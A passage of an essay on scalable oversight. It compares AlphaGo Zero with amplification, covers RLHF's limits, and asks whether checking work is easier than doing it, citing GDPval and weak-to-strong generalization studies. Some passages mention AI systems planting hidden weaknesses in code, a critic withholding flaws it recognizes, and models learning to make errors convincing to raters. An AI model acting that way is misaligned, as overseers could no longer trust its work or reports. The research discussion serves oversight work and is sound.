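DeepMind developed the same idea independently. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe AlphaGo Zero, which started with random play and used a single network for both suggesting moves and evaluating positions. It ran 1,600 simulations for each move of its training games. In each position, the share of simulations that tried a move became the target probability $\pi_a$ for that move, and the eventual result of the game, $z$, became the target for the evaluation $v$. Training reduced the loss

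$$(z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + k\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $p_a$ is the probability the network gives to move $a$, and the last term is a penalty that discourages large network weights $\theta$.

For example, the network might give a move a probability of 10%, but 1,200 of the 1,600 simulations might try it. Training would then push the probability toward 75%, a correction that comes from search. If the player to move went on to lose, training would also lower the network's evaluation of the position, and that correction would come from the rules of the game.

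After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. The table gives the ratings after a longer, 40-day run.

| Program | Rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, which began by imitating humans | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat Fan Hui | 3,144 |
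| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

Without search, the network played its most probable move and was almost as strong as AlphaGo Fan running a search on 176 graphics processors. Training had therefore built much of the benefit of search into the network, but far from all of it, since search still added 2,130 points.

To compare self-play with imitation, Silver and colleagues trained another network with the same design on the moves and results of human games, and had it play with search. It predicted professional players' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within 24 hours of training. Silver and colleagues warn that expert data "may impose a ceiling" on systems trained to copy it.

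AlphaGo Master complicates this conclusion. It also started by imitating human games, but it then trained by self-play in the same way as AlphaGo Zero and beat top professionals 60–0 in online games. Starting from human data evidently did not limit it to human level once training rewarded wins. AlphaGo Zero beat Master in 89 of 100 games, but Master also used handcrafted features and rollouts (simulated games played to the end), so the gap may not be due to the human data.

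### The comparison with amplification

The day after DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, Christiano published *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, in which he called the program a "proof-of-concept" for his proposal. Both methods train a fast model to match a slower process built from many calls to that model.

| | AlphaGo Zero | Amplification and distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Fast model | Network that suggests moves and predicts winners | Assistant $X$ |
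| Slower, stronger process | 1,600 simulations | Person who consults copies of $X$ |
| Distillation | Network learns to match the search | $X$ learns to match the assisted person |
| Standard of success | Who wins under the rules | What the assisted person concludes |

Christiano hoped that letting a well-intentioned model "think longer" would make it more capable without changing its aims. He did not propose using tree search to pursue simple goals in the real world, because he did not expect the result to stay aligned with what people want.

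The comparison fails in the last row of the table. Charlie Steiner, a commenter on the essay, pointed out that somebody wins a simulated game of Go even if both players move at random. Amplification has no such signal. Another commenter replied that the chain of questions eventually reaches a person who answers without help, but that person's answer is still human judgment. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable than amplification in general, and said this was part of the reason for his experiments on simple tasks.

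Suppose AlphaGo Zero's network overrates a certain arrangement of stones. The search may at first favor moves that produce it, but the program will then lose more games than its evaluations predict, and training on the results will lower its evaluations of that arrangement. If a person overrates a certain kind of argument, they will still accept it when assisted, distillation will teach $X$ to produce more of it, and repeating the cycle won't expose the mistake.

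The LessWrong user fig corrects Christiano's description of the amplification step as search plus a played-out game to see who wins. AlphaGo Zero's search, unlike the original AlphaGo's, doesn't play games out. It usually stops at a new position and relies on the network's evaluation. The real result enters after the training game is over. A single search can therefore be badly wrong, and it takes many finished games to correct the evaluations behind it.

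Game results aren't a perfect standard either. If neither player knows how to punish a bad move, the player who makes it may keep winning. But a result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the move, and once an opponent learns to punish it, the results change.

Even in Go, AlphaGo Zero's designers had to choose a scoring rule that a computer could apply. Human scoring conventions are not well defined when a game stops before the players have settled who controls which area, so the designers used Tromp–Taylor rules, which can score any final position. The computer could then score millions of games without human effort.

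### Diplomacy and the behavior of other players

AlphaGo Zero could practice against itself because Go has two players with opposite interests. The board game Diplomacy has seven players, who need one another's support to advance their armies and fleets. They write their orders in secret and reveal them all at once. A plan that depends on a neighbor's support fails if the neighbor does something else, so a program has to predict the other players as well as find good moves.

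*Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes SearchBot, a program that plays a version of Diplomacy in which players can't talk to each other. The researchers trained a network on 46,148 games from a Diplomacy website to imitate the orders of players with above-average ratings and to predict the final scores from any position.

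SearchBot looks for better orders for the current turn only. It first uses the imitation network to list likely sets of orders for every player. For each combination it considers, it uses the network to simulate everyone's next two or three turns and then predicts the final scores. A method called *regret matching* repeatedly shifts each player toward orders that would have scored better against what the others were doing. After hundreds or thousands of repetitions, SearchBot plays the orders this process has produced for its own side.

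A player's score depends on the square of the number of supply centers (key cities and regions) they hold at the end. If four players survive with 10, 8, 8 and 8 centers, the leader gets $100/292$, or about 34%. Seven equally skilled players would each average 14.3%. Against six copies of an earlier program, the imitation network scored 20.2% alone and 51.1% with search.

SearchBot also played 116 anonymous games against people on the website. Most of these games used a different scoring rule for draws. Its average score was 26.6% and it ranked 17th of 901 players, so imitation with one turn of search did better than most of the community whose games it had learned from. Two leading human players also tried to exploit the programs by playing repeated games against six copies of one program at a time. They averaged 22.5% against the imitation network but only 5.7% against SearchBot.

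In Diplomacy, human data provided something that self-play could not easily replace. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent without any human games. It became superhuman in a two-player version, but in the full game they found evidence that its strategy was incompatible with those of agents trained on human data. Several sets of conventions can work well among players who share them, and an agent that practices only with itself may settle on the wrong set for playing with people. Bakhtin and colleagues concluded that self-play alone may not be enough for superhuman performance in the full game.

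### Outcomes, opinions and search

The Diplomacy result shows that a program doesn't need to play games out to the end during search, since a learned evaluation was enough to more than double the imitation network's score. But that evaluation was learned from the final scores of human games, not from people's ratings of positions, so it still depended on outcomes. AlphaGo's experiments likewise compared different ways of learning from results and did not include a version trained on expert opinion.

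Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is closer to a test of human opinion combined with search. Its hand-designed evaluation function expressed what people believed about good and bad positions, and the computer examined thousands of times as many positions as AlphaGo did in its match with Fan Hui. People who can't see that a move is good may still recognize the strong position it leads to ten moves later, and search can use that judgment to choose the move. This resembles Christiano's suggestion that an approver could rate small steps inside a search and leave the final decision to the system.

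Silver and colleagues report that the kind of search used in chess had not been effective in Go. Go positions are very hard to evaluate, and search can extend human judgment only if that judgment is reasonably accurate for the positions where the search stops.

### Move 37 and a Go program trained on approval

In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. On the 37th move of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where conventional play favored the third or fourth. Professional commentators at first suspected a mistake. DeepMind estimated a chance of about 1 in 10,000 that a human would play the move.

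That estimate came from a network trained on human games, and AlphaGo played the move anyway. With the constants in the earlier search example, the search would first try a move with a probability of 1 in 10,000 after about 50,000 simulations. After that, whether the search selected the move would depend mainly on the evaluations.

Experts thought the move was probably worse than the alternatives, so a Go program trained on their ratings of individual moves would almost certainly have played something else. If the program had started from the same human-trained network and used the RLHF objective with $\tau=0.1$, experts would have had to rate the move about 0.92 higher than the alternatives, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the program to play it half the time.

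In *RLHF is just barely RL*, a post from August 2024, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy describes a version of this experiment in which people rate positions. They compare perhaps 100,000 pairs of Go boards, and a program then learns through RLHF from a reward model that imitates this "vibe check". Karpathy expects this would not have worked nearly as well as AlphaGo. The experts' impressions could be misleading and, much worse in his view, the program would soon find strange positions that the reward model happened to overrate.

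Karpathy's version leaves out search and new ratings. If the program looked far ahead and experts rated the positions it reached, they might recognize the advantage that move 37 eventually produced. Search similarly helped Deep Blue use a handcrafted evaluation to find moves its designers would have missed. If the experts waited until the game was over, they could approve of the winner. Their approval comes closer to the real outcome as they judge positions further ahead. But searching further would also give the program more opportunities to find positions that only looked good, so it would need new ratings or finished games to correct it.

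Karpathy also wrote that nobody had yet convincingly shown this kind of outcome-based training for a language model in an open domain at scale. Developers have since trained language models on checkable answers in mathematics and code, as RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* describes.

### Chess after AlphaZero

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced DeepMind's AlphaZero, a more general version of AlphaGo Zero. AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go from their rules and games against itself, and defeated a leading program in each.

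Later work showed that a strong player doesn't have to search during the game. In 2024, Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a network to predict how the chess program Stockfish would evaluate each available move. Without looking ahead, the network reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster strength. However, its training targets came from Stockfish's searches, so it learned to reproduce the results of search done beforehand. The chess models trained only on weak players' moves had no search results to learn from.

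People can learn from these systems too. Schut and colleagues, also working with DeepMind, extracted patterns of play from AlphaZero that did not appear in human games and illustrated them with chess positions. Four top grandmasters studied these positions and the moves AlphaZero chose in them, and all four then did better on new positions that used the same ideas. The study was small, but it suggests that experts can learn to recognize good moves they would previously have rejected. They could then reward such moves when rating another system's play, although a program trained on game results had to find the moves first.

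## Are people better at judging work than at doing it?

AlphaGo Zero could learn moves that experts would have marked down, because the rules of Go determine who won. No rule determines whether a legal brief is sound, so a system trained on lawyers' ratings can improve only in ways the lawyers recognize. How far it can surpass them depends on how much better they are at judging briefs than at writing them. If they are no better at judging, the system gains little beyond their consistency, but it could surpass them by much more if they can recognize a brilliant brief that none of them could have written.

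The approver doesn't have to judge very accurately, since random errors average out over many comparisons. But the approver has to be right more often than wrong about each kind of difference between the pieces of work being compared. An approver who is right 90% of the time overall but is always fooled by one particular mistake will teach the system to make that mistake.

### Work that is easier to check than to do

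Suppose a customer pays $2,151 without saying which invoices the money covers. Ten are unpaid, for $137, $248, $391, $416, $529, $583, $662, $704, $815 and $958. A bookkeeper might have to try hundreds of the 1,023 possible combinations to find one that fits. If an assistant suggests $248, $416, $529 and $958, the bookkeeper only has to add up four numbers. With 40 unpaid invoices there are more than a trillion combinations, and checking a suggestion still takes one sum.

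Factoring a very large number is a more extreme case. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) points out that when checking is this easy, an unreliable generator can still be useful. If an AI system is right once in 50 attempts, a person who checks each attempt will need about 50 checks on average to find a correct answer.

Jan Leike, then a leader of alignment research at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that evaluation is easier than generation in most fields. Sports fans can tell who is winning a match they could not play in, and shoppers can compare phones they could not build. Employers must be able to judge work in much less time than it takes to do, or they would not have time to manage anyone.

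Leike's most detailed example is NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Writing a paper for it takes at least 1,000 hours by his estimate, and reviewing one takes about 12 hours spread over four people. Yet separate committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. Much of that agreement could be chance, since two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree $0.25^2 + 0.75^2 = 62.5\%$ of the time. Leike claims only that reviewers can judge the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS.

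He cares about the question because he wants AI systems to do alignment research while people check it. He points out that if such research weren't easier to judge than to do, human researchers would face the same difficulty, because anyone who solved alignment couldn't convince the others.

### What early RLHF showed

The simulated backflip, which Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained with about 900 human comparisons, was an early demonstration of this gap.

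Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, found a similar gap in writing. They trained language models to summarize Reddit posts, and asked people to compare the results with summaries that users had written of their own posts. A model trained on human feedback won 61% of these comparisons. A model ten times as large, trained only to imitate the human summaries, won 43%. The human summaries were not a high standard, though, since Reddit users often write them in a hurry.

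Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), who developed Meta's Llama 2 models, argued that even skilled annotators vary a lot in how well they write, and that a model trained to imitate them learns their bad examples too. The same annotators are more consistent when they compare two responses, so an approval predictor soon learns to give the bad ones low scores. This explanation is the developers' interpretation of their own experience, not the result of a controlled test. It fits the arithmetic of random error, but it only explains how a model could match the annotators' best writing, not how it could exceed what they can recognize.

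### Flaws that a judge can't see

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth disputes the principle that checking work is generally easier than doing it. The problems in NP, which people often cite as support, are by definition ones whose solutions are easy to check, so they don't show that checking is easier in general. His counterexample is the task of writing a program that eventually stops running. This is easy to do, since the program can just print a word and stop, but no procedure can determine for every possible program whether it will stop.

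The bookkeeper would have a similar problem if the assistant reported that *no* combination of invoices matched a payment. Adding up one combination can confirm that a match exists, but it can't confirm that there is no match. Even a match can be wrong. The invoices for $391, $416, $529 and $815 also add up to $2,151, and the bookkeeper can't tell from the sum which four the customer meant to pay.

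One commenter on Wentworth's post replied that a client doesn't have to accept a program whose behavior is unclear and can ask for one that obviously stops. Another noted that many websites already do something like this. They let users format posts with a few simple symbols instead of raw HTML, the code behind web pages, because it is hard to be sure that a piece of HTML is harmless. Approvers can likewise make judging easier by rejecting whatever they can't follow, but then they also reject good work that is hard to follow, such as move 37.

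Wentworth also argued that reviewing papers seems easy only because reviewers don't have to catch every error. He expected that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing an error carried the death penalty. The first commenter replied that nobody would feel competent to write papers under that rule either, and that delegating work to AI requires only a reasonable chance of catching a problem.

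How often raters must notice a flaw for training to discourage it depends on how much the flaw raises the score when they miss it. Suppose raters give a sound report 0.7, and give a flawed but more impressive report 0.8 if they miss the flaw and 0.3 if they notice it. If 30% of raters notice, the flawed report averages 0.65, and training favors the sound one. If only 10% notice, the flawed report averages 0.75, and training favors the flawed one. The two reports score equally when 20% notice, so raters can miss most errors and still train a system to avoid them, as long as they don't miss too many of the same kind.

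Some flaws are almost impossible to see in the finished product. Leike mentions nutritional supplements, which often contain less of the active ingredient than the label claims. Buyers would need laboratory equipment to find out, so the market is full of bad products. He also worries about code from a malicious AI system. Someone who controls only the random numbers used in training a model can plant a hidden weakness in it, and a reviewer who doesn't know the trick would approve the code. If the code is too dangerous to run, rewriting it from scratch may be easier than finding the flaw.

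Raters also miss ordinary errors. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to find mistakes in other models' answers. The model found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had marked "flawless". Raters may do even worse once a system has been trained on their approval, since it can learn to make its errors convincing.

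### When professionals grade AI against their peers

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, is the largest recent comparison of professional and AI work. Professionals in 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years of experience, supplied both the tasks and the finished work. AI models then did the same tasks. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation read the request and ranked two or more unlabeled pieces of work.

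Professionals reported taking 404 minutes on average to do one of these tasks. Judging an AI model's attempt took 109 minutes. If an expert reviews one attempt by an AI system and redoes the task whenever the attempt falls short, the review saves time only if the attempt is good enough in more than $109/404 = 27\%$ of cases. GPT-4o's work beat the human's only 12.5% of the time, so by this calculation using it would have slowed experts down.

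Taking less time doesn't make a judgment right. Two graders agreed with each other 71% of the time. If each grader independently picks the better work with probability $p$, and there are no ties, they agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

This equals 0.71 when $p$ is about 0.82 or 0.18. The agreement rate therefore fits graders who are right 82% of the time and graders who are right 18% of the time equally well, because people who usually make the same mistake also agree.

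The best model in the original study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied against the human professional in 47.6% of comparisons. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported win-or-tie rates of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Random grading errors would pull the split between wins and losses toward even, so they can't explain such lopsided results. Counting ties in the model's favor does raise the figures somewhat.

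A shared preference for polish could explain part of the advantage. Patwardhan and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on layout and formatting, and GPT-5 on accuracy. When they told GPT-5 to check its work more carefully, mostly for formatting problems, graders preferred it 5 percentage points more often. Good formatting is part of good professional work, but a grader sees it immediately and may need an hour to find a wrong number in a spreadsheet. Graders could also sometimes guess which work came from an AI model, because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

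Win rates also don't measure how serious each loss is. A second group of experts examined the tasks GPT-5 had lost and judged about 3% of its failures to be catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis. In 23% of the ratings, they disagreed with the first grader and preferred GPT-5's work.

For HealthBench, another OpenAI test, 262 physicians wrote scoring criteria for 5,000 conversations about health, and an AI model applied the criteria (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025). When physicians tried to improve on models' responses, they succeeded with those from September 2024 models but not with those from April 2025 models. The profession's written criteria could therefore reward answers that individual physicians couldn't improve on, at least in the unfamiliar job of writing chatbot replies.

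Models do less well when an employer grades them on work its own staff do. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, tested models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by its standards for employees. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including these two newer ones, and none met the employee standard.

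Part of the difference is probably that GDPval's instructions give the model all the context it needs, while Epoch's tasks require it to gather context for itself. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut their instructions to 42% of the original length, GPT-5 did worse. The judges also differ, and an employer who has to use the work may notice shortcomings that an outside grader would not.

The GDPval results make it likely that many professionals would now prefer an AI model's work to their own on well-specified tasks. In that sense, AI systems already exceed typical approvers by the approvers' own standards. But these models learned from many sources besides professional approval, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from that approval. They also can't show whether the graders' standards are right, because they measure quality only by what the graders preferred. If accountants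 generally overlook a certain kind of error, a model that makes that error won't rank lower for it.

### Asking the judge for less

Ranking two finished reports requires an overall verdict on each, and some researchers try to use narrower judgments instead. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes a method in which experts only have to say whether an answer from their own field is correct. For example, a cardiologist may be unable to diagnose a patient but still be sure that the problem isn't heart disease.

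Each multiple-choice question goes to one randomly chosen expert, who is responsible for one of the $K$ options. If the expert confirms the option, the question has an ordinary correct answer. If the expert rules it out, all that anyone knows is that this option is wrong. Among the questions with a ruled-out option, let $A$ be the AI system's accuracy and $q$ the share in which it avoids that option. It always avoids the option when it is right. When it is wrong, it has picked one of the $K-1$ wrong options, and avoids the ruled-out one with probability $(K-2)/(K-1)$. So

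$$q = A + (1-A)\,\frac{K-2}{K-1}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad A = (K-1)\,q - (K-2).$$

With four options, a system that avoids the ruled-out one 90% of the time is right 70% of the time, even if nobody knows the answer to any individual question. Each judgment gives less information than a correct answer would, so the method needs more of them: at 70% accuracy, about 386 ruled-out options give as precise an estimate as 100 correct answers. An error of 2 percentage points in the measured rate of avoiding the ruled-out option also becomes an error of 6 points in the estimated accuracy.

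Yin and colleagues used estimates of this kind to choose between designs for AI agents, and the agents improved. A system trained this way could become better than any one of the experts at questions that cross their fields. It would still depend on their combined knowledge, and on each expert being right about their own field.

Another approach is to have a weak supervisor criticize work instead of grading it. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a strong language model answers a question, a weaker one comments on the answer, and the strong one revises it. The critic can help without solving the problem, for example by pointing out that the answer ignores a condition.

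| Test | Strong model alone | After the weak model's critique |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | 50.5% | 52.0% |
| Following detailed instructions | 61.6% | 72.1% |
| Competition mathematics | 71.7% | 75.0% |

In mathematics, the critic could solve only 40% of the problems itself. But the test had just 60 problems, so the improvement amounts to two more correct answers. The gain in following instructions is much larger, though the critiques may not account for most of it. When the researchers deliberately reused critiques that had turned a correct answer into a wrong one, the strong model still scored 68.3%. It may have benefited mainly from a second attempt, and the experiment didn't test how well it did when revising without a critique.

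Jin and colleagues then trained the strong model to give the improved answers without the critic. Its accuracy on science questions rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the last round. The training kept only critiques that led to a correct answer, so it needed an answer key. A key already provides the standard for judging answers, so a weak critic isn't needed for that. On questions without a key, someone has to judge which critiques are good.

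### AI critics that help human judges

Shah and colleagues expect oversight to become harder as AI systems move further ahead of the people overseeing them, and they plan to use AI in that oversight. When a critic points out a flaw, the overseer can check that specific complaint, which is easier than searching the whole document for mistakes. Debate also relies on checking being easier than searching. One commenter on Wentworth's post had looked at entries to a contest for hiding malicious behavior in innocent-looking code, and thought laypeople could recognize the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out.

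Leike reports that people helped by an AI critic found 50% more flaws than people working alone. The critic was not superhuman, and the task was not hard for people. He suggests that the human judges may not have been very careful, or that even a mediocre model is good at noticing random flaws.

The critic that McAleese and colleagues trained caught more bugs in code than contractors paid to review it, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones, so the human judges still helped by rejecting false reports.

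They could not have confirmed that the critic had found every flaw. Wentworth similarly argues that people would mostly fail to notice hidden, hard-to-verify flaws even if such flaws were common. A critic might also recognize a flaw and not mention it. To test for this, Leike's team compared how well a model could tell good answers from bad ones with how well it could explain what was wrong with the bad ones. The difference was surprisingly small, which Leike found encouraging, but it did not shrink as the models grew larger.

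## Does a strong learner recover the truth or copy its supervisor's errors?

An AI critic can point out mistakes that an approver would miss, but some mistakes will still remain in the training labels. A capable learner might copy them, as the SmartVault's human simulator does, or it might treat the labels as a rough indication of the task and do the task properly, as the elicitation argument predicts.

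To find out which happens, researchers need a learner more capable than its supervisor and correct answers to score both against. People usually don't have correct answers for work they can't judge. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI avoided this problem by using a small language model as the supervisor instead of a human.

### A small model supervises a large one

The experiment has four steps. All the models start out pretrained on general text, and *fine-tuning* means training them further on one task.

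1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Have the supervisor label new examples, which it does with some mistakes.
3. Fine-tune a much larger model, the student, on the supervisor's labels alone.
4. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the *strong ceiling*, the most the large model could be expected to achieve.

The result is the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

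$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}.$$

A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means the student does as well as it would if trained on correct labels. In a side experiment with photographs, the supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that was right 56.6% of the time. A stronger student trained on AlexNet's labels reached 64.2%, and the same student trained on correct labels reached 74.9%. Its PGR was therefore $7.6/18.3$, or about 42%.

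A smaller student reached only 60.7% accuracy, but its ceiling was 63.7%, so its PGR was 58%. PGR measures how much of the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and the student's ceiling the student closes, so a student with a higher PGR can still be less accurate than another.

Burns and colleagues ran their main experiments on models from the GPT-4 family. The largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. The tasks were answering 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions, finding the best first move in chess puzzles, and *reward modeling*, which here meant predicting which of two ChatGPT responses people had preferred.

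| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning | What raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Above 20% even across very wide gaps, often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, sometimes above 40% when the two models were close in size | Crossing the gap in several small steps |
| Reward modeling | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Extra training on the responses, without the ratings |

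Students beat their supervisors in nearly every combination, even though training rewarded them only for matching the supervisor. But the results were worst on reward modeling, the task closest to predicting approval. Burns and colleagues conclude that ordinary RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models. They don't know why students did so much better on the language questions.

The "correct" labels in reward modeling were human preferences, so the low PGR means that a large model predicted these preferences only slightly better than its small supervisor did. It can't show whether either model could judge responses better than the people who labeled them.

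### Trusting the student's own answer

The largest improvement came from an extra term in training, the *auxiliary confidence loss*. For each question, it replaces the supervisor's label with a blend:

$$\text{target} = (1-\alpha)\,f_w(x) + \alpha\,\hat f(x).$$

Here $f_w(x)$ is the probability the supervisor gives to "yes", and $\hat f(x)$ is the student's current answer, rounded to 0 or 1. The weight $\alpha$ rises from zero early in training to 0.75 for the largest students.

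Suppose the supervisor assigns a statement an 80% chance of being true and the student leans toward false. The target is $0.25 \times 0.8 + 0.75 \times 0 = 0.2$, so training makes the student more confident that the statement is false. Ordinary fine-tuning would pull the student's estimate toward 0.8.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this method raised the median PGR on the language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. It helped little, or did slight harm, when the student was not much stronger than the supervisor. That makes sense, because the method reinforces the student's existing predictions, including its mistakes. The method also relies on some information about the answers, since its rounding always counts half of each batch as "yes", and the researchers had balanced these tasks that way.

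For chess, they inserted two models of intermediate size between supervisor and student, so that each model supervised a slightly larger one. Christiano had hoped that one approval-directed system could help oversee the next in a similar way. The chain raised PGR on the chess puzzles, but in early tests it helped only a little on language questions and not at all on reward modeling.

### How much the students copied

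A student flexible enough to match any labels, trained on unlimited data from one supervisor, would reproduce all of the supervisor's answers, including the wrong ones, so its PGR would be zero. Any gain therefore has to come from supervisor mistakes that are hard to learn with limited training time and data.

The students did copy many mistakes. With ordinary fine-tuning, they agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, which is possible only if they repeated some of the errors. But a student can copy most of its supervisor's mistakes and still be more accurate. Suppose a supervisor answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 700 right. A student that agrees with 665 of the correct answers and 210 of the 300 wrong ones matches the supervisor 875 times. It is also right on the 90 questions where it rejects a wrong answer, so it gets $665 + 90 = 755$ right in total.

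The student also copied its supervisor more as training went on. When the gap between the models was wide, the student's accuracy often rose and then began to fall well before it had seen all the data once. On the language questions, stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points, but finding that moment requires correct answers.

Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to do so. Burns and colleagues suspected this was because large models have trouble predicting a small model's mistakes. To test this, they made artificial supervisors with equal accuracy but different kinds of errors. Students easily surpassed a supervisor whose errors were random. Students gained very little when they could represent the supervisor's answers exactly, because those answers depended only on features the students also had.

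In the most extreme test, the researchers added the supervisor's opinion to the end of each question, so copying what was written there became the easiest thing for the student to learn. Although the students were just as capable as before, the average PGR fell from around 20% to 0.2% with ordinary fine-tuning, and from around 80% to about 5% with the confidence loss.

A student model's answers can still differ from what can be read from its internal activations. A linear classifier trained on the large model's activations with correct labels averaged 72% accuracy. After the model was fine-tuned on the supervisor's flawed labels, a new classifier trained the same way reached 78%. Fully fine-tuning the model on correct labels gave 82%. Fine-tuning on flawed labels therefore made the right answers easier to extract from the activations, by more than the model's own outputs showed, but extracting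 them still required correct labels.

### The gain and the misfit

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove when a gain must occur. Let the error $E$ of a model be the average squared difference between its predictions and the truth, and let the *misfit* $M$ be the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the supervisor's. Then

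$$E_{\text{student}} \le E_{\text{supervisor}} - M.$$

The student improves on its supervisor by at least as much as it fails to match it.

The proof is a version of Pythagoras' theorem. Everything the student could learn can be pictured as a flat sheet, with the truth as a point on the sheet and the supervisor's predictions as a point above it. Training moves the student to the point on the sheet closest to the supervisor, which is directly below it. The supervisor, the student and the truth then form a right-angled triangle, so the squared distance from supervisor to truth equals the squared distance from supervisor to student plus the squared distance from student to truth. If the supervisor's squared error is 0.25 and its squared distance from the student is 0.16, the student's squared error is 0.09.

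This result assumes that the predictions are numbers scored by squared error and that training finds the best possible fit to the supervisor. It also assumes that the set of functions the student can learn contains the truth and is *convex*, meaning that a blend of any two functions in the set is also in the set. The set is convex if fine-tuning adjusts only the last linear layer of a network. Charikar and colleagues show that if the truth is slightly outside the set, or data are limited, the result gains error terms that shrink as the student's representation improves and the data grow. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the result to classification and replace the convexity assumption with a student that blends the predictions of several models.

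The theorem promises nothing for a student that can match its supervisor exactly, because its misfit is zero. And disagreement is a good sign only if the student is able to represent the truth. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work out the case where it can't. For a student that learns by the same kind of projection,

$$\text{gain} = (\text{supervisor's error the student can't represent}) - (\text{truth it can't represent}).$$

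Disagreement between the student and its supervisor doesn't by itself show which is more accurate. In one of their examples, both make exactly the same predictions in two possible worlds that differ only in the true values. In the first world, the supervisor's squared error is 3.25 and the student's is 4.25, so training on the supervisor's labels produced a less accurate student. In the second, the supervisor's error is 11.25 and the student's is 8.25, so the student improved on its supervisor. No amount of unlabeled data can show which world is the real one.

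For the same reason, the most accurate supervisor may not be the best one to choose. Li and Cai describe two cases in which the supervisors have an average squared error of 5, but the student ends up with an error of 3 in one case and 6 in the other. The difference depends on whether the supervisors' large errors are of a kind that the student can learn. In this linear setting, a developer can choose the right supervisor using a modest number of correct labels. The number needed depends on how many supervisors are being compared rather than on the size of the student.

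Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explain how a classifier can correct its supervisor's mistakes when similar cases have correct labels. In one example, a crude supervisor calls any review containing "incredible" positive and any review containing "horrible" negative. This rule would mislabel "an incredible waste of money" but get "a horrible waste of money" right. A student that only counts words can copy the rule perfectly, but one that treats the two phrases as nearly the same will tend to give them the same label, so it can't copy the mistake without getting the other phrase wrong. If most mislabeled reviews have many correctly labeled neighbors, such a student does best to ignore the mistakes. It can also judge reviews that contain neither word, which the supervisor left unlabeled.

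This process would not correct an error shared by a whole neighborhood of cases. If raters overrate every hedged answer, as OpenAI's contractors may have done, the neighbors of a wrongly labeled hedged answer are mostly other hedged answers with the same wrong label.

### What pretraining adds

Some theoretical work finds gains even when the student has no knowledge that the supervisor lacks. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), the student and supervisor are linear models of the same kind, and the student is trained on too few labels to reproduce the supervisor exactly. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026), the student benefits because training stops before it learns too many of the supervisor's mistakes.

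These gains come from correcting a supervisor that fitted its own data badly. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) shows that if the supervisor is tuned as well as possible, a student can't improve the rate at which errors fall as the data grow. If the supervisor is badly tuned, a student can sometimes reach the best possible rate, even when the supervisor's error would never fall to zero. Goldberg's formulas had a similar limit, since they improved on individual clinicians but not on the average of all 29.

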